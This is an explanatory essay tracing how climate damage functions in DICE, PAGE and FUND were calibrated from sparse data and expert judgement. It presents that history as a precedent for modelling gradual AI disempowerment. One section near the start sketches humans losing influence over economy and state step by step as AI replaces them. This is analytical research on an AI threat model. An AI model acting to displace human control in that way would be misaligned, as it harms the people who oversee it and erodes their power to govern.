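# Climate damage functions as a precedent for calibrating AI disempowerment models without data

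## What a damage function is and why there is little data to fit it to

An integrated assessment model (IAM) represents the economy and the climate in one set of equations, so that emissions, warming and losses affect one another. Economists use these models to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the cost of the warming that would follow without the cuts. The most widely used is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, first built it around 1990 and last revised it in full, with Lint Barrage of ETH Zurich, as DICE-2023. Its central equation is the damage function, which converts a level of global warming into a share of world output lost. Nobody has observed the loss at most of the warming levels to which economists apply this equation.

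### From output to warming and back

*Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes DICE-2023, which models the world economy in five-year steps. The economy makes one all-purpose good from capital, labour and a given level of technology. Production emits carbon dioxide, and the ratio of emissions to output falls at first by 1.5% a year. Oceans and land absorb a share of the emissions, which shrinks as the total grows. The rest raises the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, which traps more heat. Doubling the concentration warms the planet by 3 °C in the long run, with a delay because the oceans warm slowly.

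Warming then lowers output, which leaves less to invest, so the next step begins with less capital than it otherwise would. The model optimises over this loop. *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* explains that, in an earlier version of DICE, the solver searches for the split of income between consumption, investment and emission cuts that gives the highest welfare over time.

Without a damage function, emissions in the model would still warm the planet, but the warming would have no economic cost, and the best climate policy would be to have none. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the damage function as the most contested object in the literature on these models, and counts its convexity (how sharply the curve bends upward) among the most important determinants of a model's optimal carbon tax.

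### The equation

Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in the working paper *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, give the function with its coefficient:

Ω = 0.003467 × T²

Here T is the rise in global mean surface temperature since 1765, in degrees Celsius, and Ω is the fraction of output lost. At 3 °C, T² is 9 and the loss is 3.12%. The loss rises to 7.0% at 4.5 °C and 12.5% at 6 °C.

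The loss enters the production equation as a multiplier:

Q = (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

K is capital, L is labour, A is the level of technology and Λ is the share of output spent on cutting emissions. If capital, labour and technology would yield $100 trillion in some year, then, ignoring the cost of emission cuts, the world keeps $96.88 trillion at 3 °C of warming and about $87.5 trillion at 6 °C. The loss is a share of output, so its dollar value grows with the economy. In the working paper's projection under current policies, world output is about $774 trillion in 2100 and the loss is 5.0%, or roughly $40 trillion a year.

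In the equation, temperature alone represents everything that climate change does. A planet that reached 3 °C of warming last year therefore loses the same share of output as one that has been there for a century, although sea level would differ greatly between them. The share also does not depend on how fast the world warmed or how rich it is. Barrage and Nordhaus state these simplifications, and they call damages one of the thorniest issues in the economics of climate change.

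Economists use these losses to calculate the social cost of carbon (SCC), a figure that governments use directly. The SCC is the present value of the harm done by one more ton of carbon dioxide. In principle, an economist finds it by running the model twice, the second time with an extra ton in one year, and adding up the discounted differences in consumption over all later years. Most of the harm from a ton emitted today falls decades or centuries from now, so the SCC depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the model reduces future losses to a present value. For a ton emitted in 2020, Barrage and Nordhaus get an SCC of $32 with a 5% discount rate and $485 with a 1% rate.

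The damage function also has a large effect, though a less dramatic one. Replacing the original curve with one about three times as high raises the social cost of carbon (SCC) under the best policy from $50 to $124. Regulators weigh such figures against the costs of emissions rules, and the choice of inputs can change them greatly. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* revised the damage functions, discounting, climate model and economic projections, and estimated $185 a ton when the US government's value was $51.

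### How far the record reaches

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, publishes the official figure for warming to date. WMO's *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026) puts 2025 at 1.43 °C above the average of 1850–1900, with a margin of 0.13 °C either way. Single years wobble. For the part that human activity has caused, Forster and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, give 1.37 °C in 2025, rising by 0.27 °C per decade. Single months can run much hotter: November 2026 reached 2.05 °C in preliminary data from Europe's Copernicus programme, as The Straits Times reported in *Global warming hits new monthly high as November tops 2 deg C* (2026), with a strong El Niño on top of the long-term trend. A damage function takes the long-term level as its input, and that level is still below 1.5 °C. (DICE counts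 from 1765, which makes its temperatures slightly higher than WMO's.)

Economists apply the curve to much higher warming, between about 3 and 6 °C. In the published DICE-2023 paper, warming under current policies reaches 3.6 °C in 2100. The working paper by Barrage and Nordhaus, which uses slightly different settings, projects 3.80 °C in 2100 and 5.42 °C in 2150.

Barrage and Nordhaus warn that they calibrated the equation for warming of 1 to 4 °C and that evidence beyond that range is very limited. In their working paper, they justify the cut-off by saying that the scenarios stay within the range for the first hundred years. That is true of most of them, but the current-policy run must cross 4 °C within a decade or so of 2100, and a standard run of the model covers 500 years. A discount rate of 4 or 5% keeps the later centuries from dominating the SCC, but a rate of 1% is much less effective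 at this.

Even between 1 and 4 °C, most of the curve covers temperatures that no modern economy has experienced. *Feedback, Dynamics, and Optimal Control in Climate Economics* (2018) attributes the difficulty of specifying damages partly to the impossibility of experiments. There is only one planet, with one history of warming. Data on a hot year in one country are easy to find, but such a year differs from a permanently hotter world, in which seas have risen and every trading partner is hot as well.

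### Estimating a number and choosing one

An economist estimates a parameter by collecting observations, finding the value that fits them best and reporting a margin of error. Somebody with better observations can later show that the estimate was wrong. A modeller who calibrates a parameter instead first picks a result that the model ought to reproduce, then solves for the value that reproduces it. The algebra is the same whether that result is a measurement or a judgement.

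In an earlier version of DICE, the fraction of world output left after climate damage was 1 / (1 + aT²). *Feedback, Dynamics, and Optimal Control in Climate Economics* reports that the coefficient a was set to give a loss of 2% at 3 °C. Substituting 3 for T and 0.98 for the remaining fraction gives an a of about 0.0023. The coefficient in DICE-2023 comes from a similar calculation, 0.0312 divided by 9. Its four significant figures come from the division, not from precise measurement. The coefficient depends on the 3.12% loss, which is the sum of a synthesis of published estimates, an extra loss for tipping points and an allowance for whatever the estimates leave out.

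The damage function in the 2023 version of DICE includes an allowance for omissions, half a percent of output at 3 °C, which Barrage and Nordhaus call a judgmental adjustment. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review that uses DICE-2016 as its example, describes the parameters of DICE as estimated from historical data or from projections. That is reasonable for population or the carbon intensity of output, but it overstates the role of data in the damage function, at least for the 2023 version. Other researchers use the finished function unchanged. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses it as the main specification and keeps the rival curves for sensitivity tests.

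A calibration point is a level of warming paired with the loss assigned to it, and the modeller makes the curve pass through that point. One point can fix one coefficient but cannot show which functional form is right, that is, whether loss rises linearly with warming, with its square, or more steeply.

### One point, three curves

Keep the calibration point of DICE-2023, a loss of 3.12% at 3 °C, and let the exponent n vary:

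loss = 3.12% × (T / 3)^n

Setting n = 2 gives the DICE equation again. The other exponents give curves that match it at 3 °C but at no other level of warming above zero.

| Exponent | Loss at 1.2 °C | Loss at 3 °C | Loss at 4 °C | Loss at 6 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% | 3.12% | 4.2% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 0.50% | 3.12% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0.20% | 3.12% | 7.4% | 25% |

At 6 °C the steepest curve gives a loss of a quarter of world output, four times the loss on the straight line. At 1.2 °C, roughly the warming at which DICE-2023 starts in 2020, the steepest curve gives the smallest loss. So a finding that warming has done little economic harm so far would not be a good reason to expect little harm at 6 °C. If the loss at 3 °C really is 3.12%, a very small loss today is evidence for the steepest curve.

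It is hard to tell from the economic record which of the three curves is right. At 1.2 °C they differ by at most about one percent of output, and to detect a difference of that size an economist would have to know what the world would have produced without any warming. That can't be observed, so it has to be estimated with a model of growth, and growth is hard to predict. In DICE-2023, Barrage and Nordhaus assume a standard deviation of 1 percentage point a year in the average growth of consumption per person. An error of that size, sustained for ten years, changes consumption per person by about 10%. The gap between the straight line and the cube at 1.2 °C, spread over a century of warming, is about a hundredth of a percentage point of growth a year, which is about a hundred times smaller than that standard deviation. Their figure is an assumption about future growth, not a test of what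 past data can reveal, but it gives the scale of the problem.

Estimates of world output are imprecise by comparison. Even for 2015, a year already past, DICE-2016 puts world output at $113.4 trillion and DICE-2023 puts it at $118.3 trillion, both in 2019 dollars, according to the working paper by Barrage and Nordhaus. The difference is about 4%, more than three times the largest loss in the 1.2 °C column. The original 1992 model projected $41.9 trillion for 2015, mostly because it converted currencies at market exchange rates, while the later versions use purchasing power. Barrage and Nordhaus call the record of their output projections "a complete disaster".

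Waiting ten years for more data would barely help to distinguish the three curves, even if the change in losses were measured perfectly, because warming is now in the one range where the curves are almost parallel. If warming continues at 0.27 °C per decade from 1.37 °C, the next ten years add 0.28 percentage points to the loss with an exponent of 1, 0.28 with an exponent of 2 and 0.21 with an exponent of 3. The straight line and the square have the same slope at 1.5 °C, and the cube becomes steeper than the line only at 1.73 °C. The curves diverge clearly after 2 °C, but by then much of the warming that the damage function was supposed to inform decisions about will already have happened.

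### The same gap in models of AI and human influence

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans lose influence over the economy, state and culture step by step as AI replaces them, without a sudden takeover. Researchers began to turn it into equations in 2025 and 2026. Such models need coupling strengths, which are parameters that set how strongly a change in one part of the model, such as human income, changes another, such as human political influence. No past society shows how much of their hold on governments people would lose if the share of income they earn by working fell to a tenth of what it is now, because every state on record has depended on human workers, soldiers and officials. History offers only modest movements in labour's share of income, with many other things changing at the same time. A nearly proportional coupling can match those movements about as well as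 one that stays weak until human work is almost worthless and then becomes very strong. The modeller has to choose between them, and the forecast for a largely automated society depends on the choice.

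## The first numbers and the first expert survey, 1991 to 2000

Economists got their first figures for the loss from global warming by going through the national accounts one industry at a time. Nordhaus (1991), in *To Slow or Not to Slow*, estimated what would happen to the United States if greenhouse gases reached the equivalent of a doubling of carbon dioxide, which he assumed would cause 3 °C of warming. He called the social and economic effects of climate change "terra incognita" and hoped for an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

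### Counting losses by sector

Nordhaus divided US national income in 1981, about $2.4 trillion, by exposure to the climate. Farms, forestry and fisheries accounted for about 3% of it. Another 10% came from moderately exposed activities such as construction, shipping, energy, hotels and recreation, and from the rent on land. He judged that climate change would have a negligible effect on the other 87%, which included manufacturing, mining, finance, trade, government and most services. He gave heart surgery and microprocessor manufacturing as examples of work done in carefully controlled environments.

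He then put a dollar value on whatever he could in the exposed industries, mostly with figures from a 1988 report by the US Environmental Protection Agency.

| Item | Gain or loss (billions of 1981 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Farms | between −10.6 and +9.7 |
| Electricity demand | −1.65 |
| Non-electric heating | +1.16 |
| Land lost to the sea | −1.55 |
| Protection of sheltered coasts | −0.90 |
| Protection of open coasts | −2.84 |
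| Central total | −6.23 |

Forestry, construction, shipping, water supply and recreation have only a sign or a question mark instead of a number, so they add nothing to the total. The other entries add up to the total if the one for farms is −0.45, the midpoint of its range.

Nordhaus estimated a loss of $6.23 billion, or 0.26% of US national income, with about 85% of it from sea-level rise. Using the worst figure for farms raised the loss to 0.68%, while using the best figure turned it into a gain of 0.16%. The estimate therefore did not settle whether warming would hurt the US economy, and Nordhaus saw "no strong presumption of substantial net economic damages".

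The 87% matters more than any entry in the table, because a loss of just 0.3% across those industries would have doubled his total. In *Warming the World*, Nordhaus and Boyer (2000) repeated the exercise with 1994 data and put 94% of US output in the negligible class, which they defined as a loss of less than 2% of an industry's output at 2.5 °C. If every industry in that class lost just under 2%, the country would lose almost 1.9% of its output, about four times the 0.45% that they estimated for the United States from all causes.

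Both counts also leave out the effect on an industry when another industry it depends on fails. An industry's share of income is a poor guide to the size of that effect. Farms earned less than 3% of US income in 1981 because food was plentiful and cheap, but a severe shortage would have cost the country far more than 3%.

### From 0.26% to 1.33%

Nordhaus knew that the national accounts omit much, including health, biological diversity, environmental quality and the amenities of everyday life. To allow for these omissions, he raised the loss from about a quarter of a percent to about 1%, an adjustment he called "purely ad hoc". About three quarters of his working estimate was therefore an allowance for things he had not measured. His hunch was that the true figure was unlikely to exceed 2%. He applied the 1% figure to the whole world by assuming that the world economy of 2050 would have the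 same mix of industries as the United States in 1981, though he warned that small and poor countries might suffer severely.

The allowance directly affected how large a cut in emissions the estimates supported. With a discount rate one percentage point above the growth rate, the counted loss alone implied damage of $1.83 per ton of carbon, which gave very little reason to cut carbon dioxide. The 1% loss implied $7.33 and an 11% cut in greenhouse gases, mostly in chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant gases that governments were already phasing out to protect the ozone layer. A 2% loss would have implied $14.65. Nordhaus's high case gave $66 and a cut of about one third, but it also set the discount rate equal to the growth rate, which had a larger effect than doubling the loss.

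For the first version of DICE he needed a figure for the whole world. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, retrace the steps. Nordhaus began with a US loss of 0.25%, raised it to 1% for the omissions and then to 1.33%, because poorer countries depend more on farming and have less capacity to adapt. The damage function of the first DICE was

d = 0.0133 × (T / 3)²

where d is the fraction of world output lost. The calibration point of 1.33% at 3 °C is about five times the loss that Nordhaus had counted for the United States.

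The squared term in DICE was a separate decision. In the 1991 article, Nordhaus drew the harm from each extra unit of greenhouse gas as a wavy line because so little was known about its shape. For the calculations, he assumed that every extra unit does the same harm, though he conceded in a footnote that it would be more plausible for each unit to do more harm than the last. According to Roughgarden and Schneider, Nordhaus made the DICE curve quadratic because other researchers had suggested that large climate changes would do disproportionately more damage than small ones.

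That is a reason to choose an exponent above 1, but not to choose 2 over 1.5 or 3. The sector accounts covered only one level of warming, so they could not determine the exponent. A square is at least convenient, because the harm from one more degree then grows in proportion to the warming so far. The first DICE model gives a loss of 5.32% at 6 °C.

### Comparing warm places with cool ones

Nordhaus treated most of the economy as safe from warming because people prosper in many different climates, and he thought that skills, technology and access to markets matter far more to most businesses than temperature does. This argument is an informal use of the cross-section method, in which researchers collect data from many places at one date and relate an outcome, such as farm income or illness, to local temperature. They then use the difference between a place at 15 °C and a place at 18 °C to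 estimate what 3 °C of warming would do to the cooler one. Economists call the farming version Ricardian, after David Ricardo, the nineteenth-century economist who explained the rent of land by its productivity.

Nordhaus and Boyer relied on such comparisons for several parts of their damage function. For farming, they fitted a line across regions and concluded that places with an average temperature below 11.5 °C would gain from warming and hotter places would lose. For leisure, they used diaries Americans kept in 1981, which covered about 100 activities in different states and months. People spent more time on outdoor recreation in warm weather, so they estimated that 2.5 °C of warming would bring a gain of about 0.3% of US output. They then applied the American curve to every other region, arguing that people's response to outdoor temperature is largely physiological. The result was a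 global gain of 0.29% of output, which offset more than a third of the losses they had found in farming, other markets, coasts, health and settlements.

For health, a simple comparison across regions attributes some of the effects of poverty to heat, because hot regions also tend to be poor. Nordhaus and Boyer related years of life lost to diseases such as malaria to the average temperature of eight world regions. The regression implied that 2.5 °C of warming would cost sub-Saharan Africa the equivalent of 8.8% of its output. Two other methods each gave 2.5%. The average of the three was 4.6%, which Nordhaus and Boyer lowered to 3.0% because they expected better public health to reduce these diseases whatever the temperature.

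The economist Steve Keen has a more basic objection, that differences between places at one time cannot be used to estimate the effects of warming the whole planet. Arizona is hotter than Minnesota, but the two states share one atmosphere, one sea level and one national market. If the planet warmed by as much as the gap between them, ice sheets would shrink, rainfall and ocean currents might shift, and all of Minnesota's trading partners would be hotter too, so Minnesota would not be like today's Arizona. Keen and his co-authors conclude that governments should not use models calibrated to such estimates, including DICE, to judge the economic risks of warming.

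The defence of comparisons between places is that they include adaptation. Farmers in hot regions have already chosen crops, planting dates and irrigation to suit the heat, so their results show farming after people have adjusted. A crop model that raises the temperature of a field and changes nothing else leaves out the farmer's response. Nordhaus and Boyer report that early studies of this kind often found severe losses, while Ricardian studies and others that allowed for extensive adaptation found smaller ones.

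Adaptation is a good reason to use the comparison for a cool farming region that faces two or three degrees of warming, although the comparison leaves out the cost of changing crops, canals and buildings. Adaptation does not answer Keen about changes to the planet as a whole, because no place today has been through them. Nordhaus and Boyer in effect accepted this limit when they made losses on coasts, in settlements and from catastrophes depend on global rather than local temperature.

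The comparison also can't show what India would be like at 28 or 29 °C. India's average temperature in the places where people live is 25.7 °C, already the highest of the 13 regions that Nordhaus and Boyer list.

### The survey of 1994

Sector accounts and cross-sections had little to offer on large or sudden changes, and Nordhaus turned to other people's judgement. Nordhaus (1994), in *Expert opinion on climate change*, reported in-depth interviews with 19 social and natural scientists about the economic impact of warming. They included mainstream economists, environmental economists and a few natural scientists. He gave them three scenarios:

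- A: 3 °C of warming by 2090
- B: 6 °C of warming by 2175
- C: 6 °C of warming by 2090

For each scenario, the experts gave a best guess of the loss of world output, along with 10th and 90th percentile estimates. The medians in the table come from the individual answers of 18 respondents for scenarios A and C, which Roughgarden and Schneider print. The nineteenth respondent did not complete this part of the survey.

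| Loss of world output (%) | 3 °C by 2090 | 6 °C by 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess, median | 1.85 | 5.5 |
| Best guess, mean | 3.6 | 10.4 |
| Lowest and highest best guess | 0 and 21 | 0.8 and 62 |
| Low figure, mean | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| High figure, mean | 8.0 | 21.7 |
| Natural scientists, mean best guess | 13.0 | 38.5 |
| Environmental economists, mean best guess | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| Other social scientists, mean best guess | 1.5 | 3.9 |

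The median at 3 °C is not far from the 1.33% that Nordhaus had put into DICE. The mean is almost twice the median because two people expected losses of 16.3% and 21%. Without them, the mean falls to 1.7%. Seven of the 18 thought there was at least a 10% chance of a net gain from 3 °C of warming.

At 3 °C the natural scientists expected nearly nine times the loss that the mainstream economists and other social scientists did. But the survey included very few natural scientists. Their average low, high and best-guess figures at both temperatures exactly match the averages of just two respondents, one who expected a 21% loss at 3 °C and one who expected 5%. The survey is therefore good evidence that some well-informed people disagreed enormously, but weak evidence about what natural scientists in general believed.

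The respondents disagreed partly about what to count. Roughgarden and Schneider found that those who expected large losses tended to place a larger share of those losses outside the national accounts, in things people do not buy and sell, such as health and ecosystems. For example, an economist and a natural scientist can agree on what will happen to a forest and still disagree about what the forest is worth.

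With so few respondents, the average depends heavily on how extreme answers are treated. Roughgarden and Schneider report that in a later analysis of uncertainty, Nordhaus dropped the three highest and three lowest answers before averaging. Doing the same with the best guesses at 3 °C halves the mean, to 1.8%, and removes the answers of both natural scientists. Dropping extremes makes sense if all 18 people were estimating the same thing with random errors, but it discards the most useful answers if a few of them knew of dangers the others had overlooked.

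Nordhaus also asked the experts how likely a catastrophe was, which he defined as a permanent loss of 25% of world income, roughly the fall in output during the Great Depression. Nordhaus and Boyer give the mean probability as 0.6% for scenario A and 3.4% for scenario B, with medians of 0.5% and 2.0%.

The published mean of 0.6% is hard to reconcile with the individual answers. Two of the 18 respondents gave high figures of 30% and 31.3% for the loss in scenario A, so each saw at least a 10% chance of a loss above 25%. Even if the other 16 had answered zero, the mean probability would be at least 1.1%. Either the two respondents answered the catastrophe question quite differently, perhaps because it asked about a permanent loss, or the published mean leaves out some of the highest answers. The discrepancy matters because Nordhaus and Boyer later based the largest part of their damage function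 on this figure from a magazine article.

### The survey answers inside DICE

Tim Roughgarden, then a computer scientist at Cornell, and Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, replaced Nordhaus's estimate in the first DICE with the experts' answers to see how the model's recommendations would change. They kept the rest of the model the same.

They began by turning the answers into curves of the form d = a × T^b. Two points fix both numbers, because warming doubles between 3 and 6 °C. If the loss also doubles, b is 1, and if it quadruples, b is 2. For all respondents together the loss rises from 3.6% to 10.4%, which gives an exponent of 1.53. The curves were:

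- natural scientists: 0.0231 × T^1.57
- environmental economists: 0.0218 × T^1.01
- other social scientists: 0.0022 × T^1.87
- all respondents: 0.0067 × T^1.53

(The curve for the other social scientists gives a loss of 6.3% at 6 °C, which does not fit the average of 3.9% printed for the same group.)

Roughgarden and Schneider observe that the groups differ mainly in the coefficient and much less in the exponent, though individuals differ in both. For the 17 respondents whose answers allow the calculation, the exponents range from 0.9 to 3.3, and 14 of them are below 2. Most of the experts therefore agreed with Nordhaus that losses grow faster than warming, but expected them to rise less steeply than in his quadratic function. Their curves lie above the DICE curve because they expected more damage at 3 °C.

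Roughgarden and Schneider's upper point is a problem because it comes from scenario C, in which the world warms by 6 °C before 2100. Some respondents probably expected extra harm from such rapid warming, but a DICE damage function does not depend on the speed of warming. Warming in the original model was also slower, reaching only 3.2 °C in 2105 under the best policy. Scenario B, which reaches 6 °C in 2175, would have been a closer match and would probably have given flatter curves.

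The new curves raised the optimal carbon tax, the charge per ton that would make emitters cut as much as the model's best policy requires. The tax was about six times as high as in the original DICE with the natural scientists' curve, and about three times as high with a curve through the average of everyone's high figures. The effect on warming was much smaller. Even the natural scientists' curve lowered warming in 2105 only from 3.20 to 2.77 °C.

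To use the full spread of opinion, Roughgarden and Schneider then fitted a probability distribution to each expert's three figures, averaged the 18 distributions with equal weight, and ran DICE 1,000 times with damage functions drawn at random from the combined distribution. That distribution has a long upper tail, with over a 10% chance of losing more than a tenth of world output at 3 °C and a 4% chance of losing half at 6 °C.

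| Optimal carbon tax (1990 dollars per ton of carbon) | 1995 | 2055 | 2105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DICE | 5.24 | 15.04 | 21.73 |
| Median of 1,000 runs | 22.85 | 51.72 | 66.98 |
| Mean of 1,000 runs | 40.42 | 84.10 | 109.73 |
| 95th percentile | 193.29 | 383.39 | 517.09 |

These prices are per ton of carbon. Dividing by 3.67 gives the price per ton of carbon dioxide, which was about $1.40 for the original 1995 tax.

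Nearly a quarter of the runs gave a 1995 tax below the original one, and another quarter gave $50 or more. Roughgarden and Schneider attribute about a third of the gap between the original tax and the mean to the experts' higher average losses. The other two thirds arise because a very severe damage function raises the tax in the model by much more than a very mild one lowers it. A modeller who runs DICE with only a best-guess damage function misses this part of the gap, even if the guess is right.

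The mean of $40 is still not a recommendation, because each run calculates the best tax for a known damage function. A government has to set one tax without knowing which function is true, and the best tax under that uncertainty may differ from the average across the 1,000 runs. Roughgarden and Schneider also warn that the combined distribution is not a consensus, since several of the experts would strongly reject it. They add that some researchers oppose averaging across groups that think about a problem differently.

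The equation for output works in the opposite direction, reducing the effect of the most extreme answers. In the first DICE, the share of output that remains after damage d is 1 / (1 + d). One respondent's high estimate for 6 °C was a 100% loss, but setting d to 1 removes only half of output. Roughgarden and Schneider noticed this and kept the equation so that their results would differ from the original only because of the damage function.

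### A price for catastrophe

Nordhaus and Boyer rebuilt the damage function for the global model DICE-99 and its regional version, RICE-99. They valued most harms by willingness to pay, the share of income that people would give up each year to avoid them. Some values were openly speculative. For example, they assumed that the United States has about $500 billion worth of vulnerable cities and ecosystems and would pay 1% of that a year to protect them.

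The ordinary losses at 2.5 °C of warming were small: 0.13% of world output in farming, 0.05% in other markets, 0.32% on coasts, 0.10% in health, and 0.17% in settlements and ecosystems. A gain of 0.29% from outdoor leisure reduced the total to 0.48%. The original DICE curve gives 0.92% at the same temperature, so without further additions the new estimate would have been about half the old one.

Nordhaus and Boyer then added catastrophe, though they wrote that there was no established method for valuing it. They started with the survey's probabilities and raised them because climate scientists had become more worried about abrupt change since the interviews. The geochemist Wallace Broecker had argued that the ocean circulation that carries heat to the North Atlantic had jumped between states in the past. In one set of model runs, warming of 4 °C within a century shut this circulation down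 for at least 1,000 years, while the same warming over two centuries only weakened it temporarily.

They doubled the survey's probability of a catastrophe at 3 °C, from 0.6% to 1.2%, and applied it to 2.5 °C. They also doubled the probability at 6 °C, from 3.4% to 6.8%. The evidence on ocean currents supports an increase, but it does not show that the factor should be two. They raised the loss in a catastrophe from 25% of world income to 30% and divided it unequally among the regions. The United States, China and Japan would each lose 22.1% of their income, Russia 33.2%, and India and western Europe 44.2% each.

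The last step was to allow for people's dislike of risk. Nordhaus and Boyer assumed a relative risk aversion of 4, which means that an extra dollar is worth 16 times as much to someone whose income has halved. Their regional figures follow from the formula

w = p × [(1 − L)^−3 − 1] / 3

where p is the probability of a catastrophe, L is the share of income lost in it, and w is the share of income that people would pay to remove the risk. For western Europe at 2.5 °C, L is 0.442, so (1 − L)^−3 is 5.76. Subtracting 1, multiplying by 0.012 and dividing by 3 gives 1.90% of income. The expected loss, probability times size, is only 0.53%. For the United States the same steps turn an expected loss of 0.27% into a payment of 0.45%.

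The result depends heavily on risk aversion. The first DICE measured welfare by the logarithm of consumption, which corresponds to a risk aversion of 1. At that value, western Europe would pay 0.70% instead of 1.90%. The formula is also an approximation that works for small risks. At 6 °C it gives 10.8% for western Europe, whereas an exact calculation gives 8.9%.

For the world as a whole, the steps add up as follows.

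| Cost of catastrophe (% of world output) | 2.5 °C | 6 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Survey probability × 25% loss | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| After doubling the probability | 0.30 | 1.70 |
| After raising the loss to 30% | 0.36 | 2.04 |
| After risk aversion, regional differences and income growth to 2100 | 1.02 | 6.94 |

The final figure for catastrophe at 2.5 °C is almost seven times what the survey answers imply on their own. Adding it to the ordinary losses brought the total to 1.50% of world output, about two thirds of it from catastrophe. For the United States, catastrophe accounted for 0.44% of output out of a total loss of 0.45%, because the other gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

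Nordhaus and Boyer drew each region's damage function as a quadratic through zero and the losses at 2.5 and 6 °C. The first DICE had assumed that damage rose with the square of warming and fitted the curve to a single point. With the second point, the curvature depended mainly on how the probability of catastrophe rises between 2.5 and 6 °C, and the only numbers for that were the doubled survey answers.

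The payment also means that no run of the model contains a catastrophe. Nordhaus had asked the experts about a catastrophe that might never happen but would permanently cut world income by a quarter if it did. In RICE-99 and DICE-99, the world instead loses about 1% of output to catastrophe every year at 2.5 °C of warming, with certainty, as if it were paying an insurance premium. The premium still gives the optimiser a reason to cut emissions.

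## The dispute over losses at extreme warming, 2006 to 2012

In 2010 the US government set an official social cost of carbon by averaging the results of three integrated assessment models: DICE, PAGE and FUND. Chris Hope built PAGE (Policy Analysis of the Greenhouse Effect) in 1991 for European decision-makers. Richard Tol built FUND (Climate Framework for Uncertainty, Negotiation and Distribution) in the early 1990s to study transfers of capital between countries. Economists were already arguing about whether any such model could be trusted at temperatures that would transform the planet.

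### Damages in PAGE and FUND

PAGE calculates economic, non-economic and catastrophic losses separately for eight regions. According to the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010), the non-catastrophic losses rise with a power of temperature, as in DICE, but Hope treated the exponent as unknown. Each run of the 2002 version draws a value between 1 and 3, whereas DICE always uses 2. PAGE also accounts for adaptation directly, so rich countries suffer no economic loss from the first 2 °C of warming.

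DICE and PAGE also treat catastrophe differently. DICE represents the risk as a premium deducted every year with certainty. In PAGE, a catastrophe becomes possible once warming passes a threshold, and its probability then rises with temperature. The threshold, the rate of increase and the size of the loss are all random, so only some runs contain a catastrophe.

The average loss in PAGE is close to the loss in DICE but does not independently confirm it. Mastrandrea, in *Calculating the Benefits of Climate Policy*, traces Hope's numbers for PAGE to estimates summarised by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. These included the estimates by Nordhaus and Boyer that also underlie DICE. Many of the market losses were extrapolated from studies of the United States.

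FUND has a separate equation for each area of harm, including farming, forestry, water, energy use, sea level, storms, ecosystems and several groups of diseases. Some losses depend on how fast the world warms as well as how much. Vulnerability also changes with development. Richer countries suffer less from malaria, for example, but place a higher value on ecosystems.

In the version that Mastrandrea plots, the world gains from the first 1 to 1.5 °C of warming above 1990, or roughly 1.6 to 2.1 °C above pre-industrial levels. Heating bills fall and fewer people die of cold. The cost of air conditioning later exceeds these gains and becomes the largest loss.

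FUND's detail does not mean that Tol had much more data. He scaled British estimates to the rest of the world for energy, the sector that accounts for most of the economic losses. FUND's default settings leave out abrupt changes such as a shutdown of the Atlantic circulation. None of the three models represents how harm in one sector can worsen harm in another, such as when a heat wave cuts the electricity supply and people lose their air conditioning.

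### The exponent in the Stern Review

The economist Nicholas Stern used a version of PAGE for the Stern Review, the 2006 report he led for the British government. He called for immediate, deep cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus recommended a slow start.

An uncertain exponent raises the average loss at high temperatures even if its middle value is 2. Averaging the earlier DICE-2023 curves with exponents of 1, 2 and 3 gives a loss of 14.6% at 6 °C, against 12.5% for the curve with an exponent of 2 alone, because the steepest curve raises the average more than the straight line lowers it. Roughgarden and Schneider had found a similar effect when they drew damage functions at random.

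Discounting had a much larger effect. Stern gave the welfare of future generations nearly the same weight as that of people alive today. With consumption growing by 2% a year, his settings imply a discount rate of about 2%, compared with 5.5% for Nordhaus. A dollar of harm a century from now is worth about 13.5 cents today for Stern and 0.4 cents for Nordhaus, a ratio of 33 to 1. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?*, Robert Pindyck (2013) later used Stern and Nordhaus as an example of how freely modellers can choose their results.

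### Weitzman's curve

Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, thought that the damage function itself was at fault. Weitzman (2012), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, took the quadratic from the 2007 version of DICE,

loss = 1 − 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)²)

and applied it to temperatures far beyond those for which Nordhaus had calibrated it. At 12 °C of warming the loss is 26%. With consumption growing by 2% a year, the world would make up a loss of that size in about 15 years.

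Weitzman cited a study of warming of 12 °C, which would probably take millennia to arrive. It found that more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, the heat and humidity would kill a person after about six hours of exposure. Like Keen, Weitzman did not accept that people's comfort in places 12 °C warmer than Yakutsk, in Siberia, showed what life would be like in a world 12 °C warmer.

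His alternative adds one term to the DICE curve:

loss = 1 − 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

Below about 2 °C the new term is so small that the two curves are almost identical. Around 6 °C it takes over.

| Warming | Loss without the last term | Loss with the last term |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 °C | 0.34% | 0.34% |
| 2 °C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3 °C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 4 °C | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 5 °C | 5.6% | 25% |
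| 6 °C | 7.9% | 50% |
| 12 °C | 26% | 99% |

At 1.2 °C of warming, the two curves differ by less than two thousandths of a percent of output, so no one could distinguish them using records of past losses.

Weitzman calculated the numbers 6.081 and 6.754 to fit two losses that he had picked himself, 50% at 6 °C and 99% at 12 °C. He chose 6 °C because it is about the limit of what people can imagine, and 12 °C because it is twice that. The study of heat stress makes an enormous loss at 12 °C plausible, but it doesn't imply 99%, and he had even less evidence for the 50%. "All damage functions are made up", he wrote, and he invited readers to substitute their own guesses.

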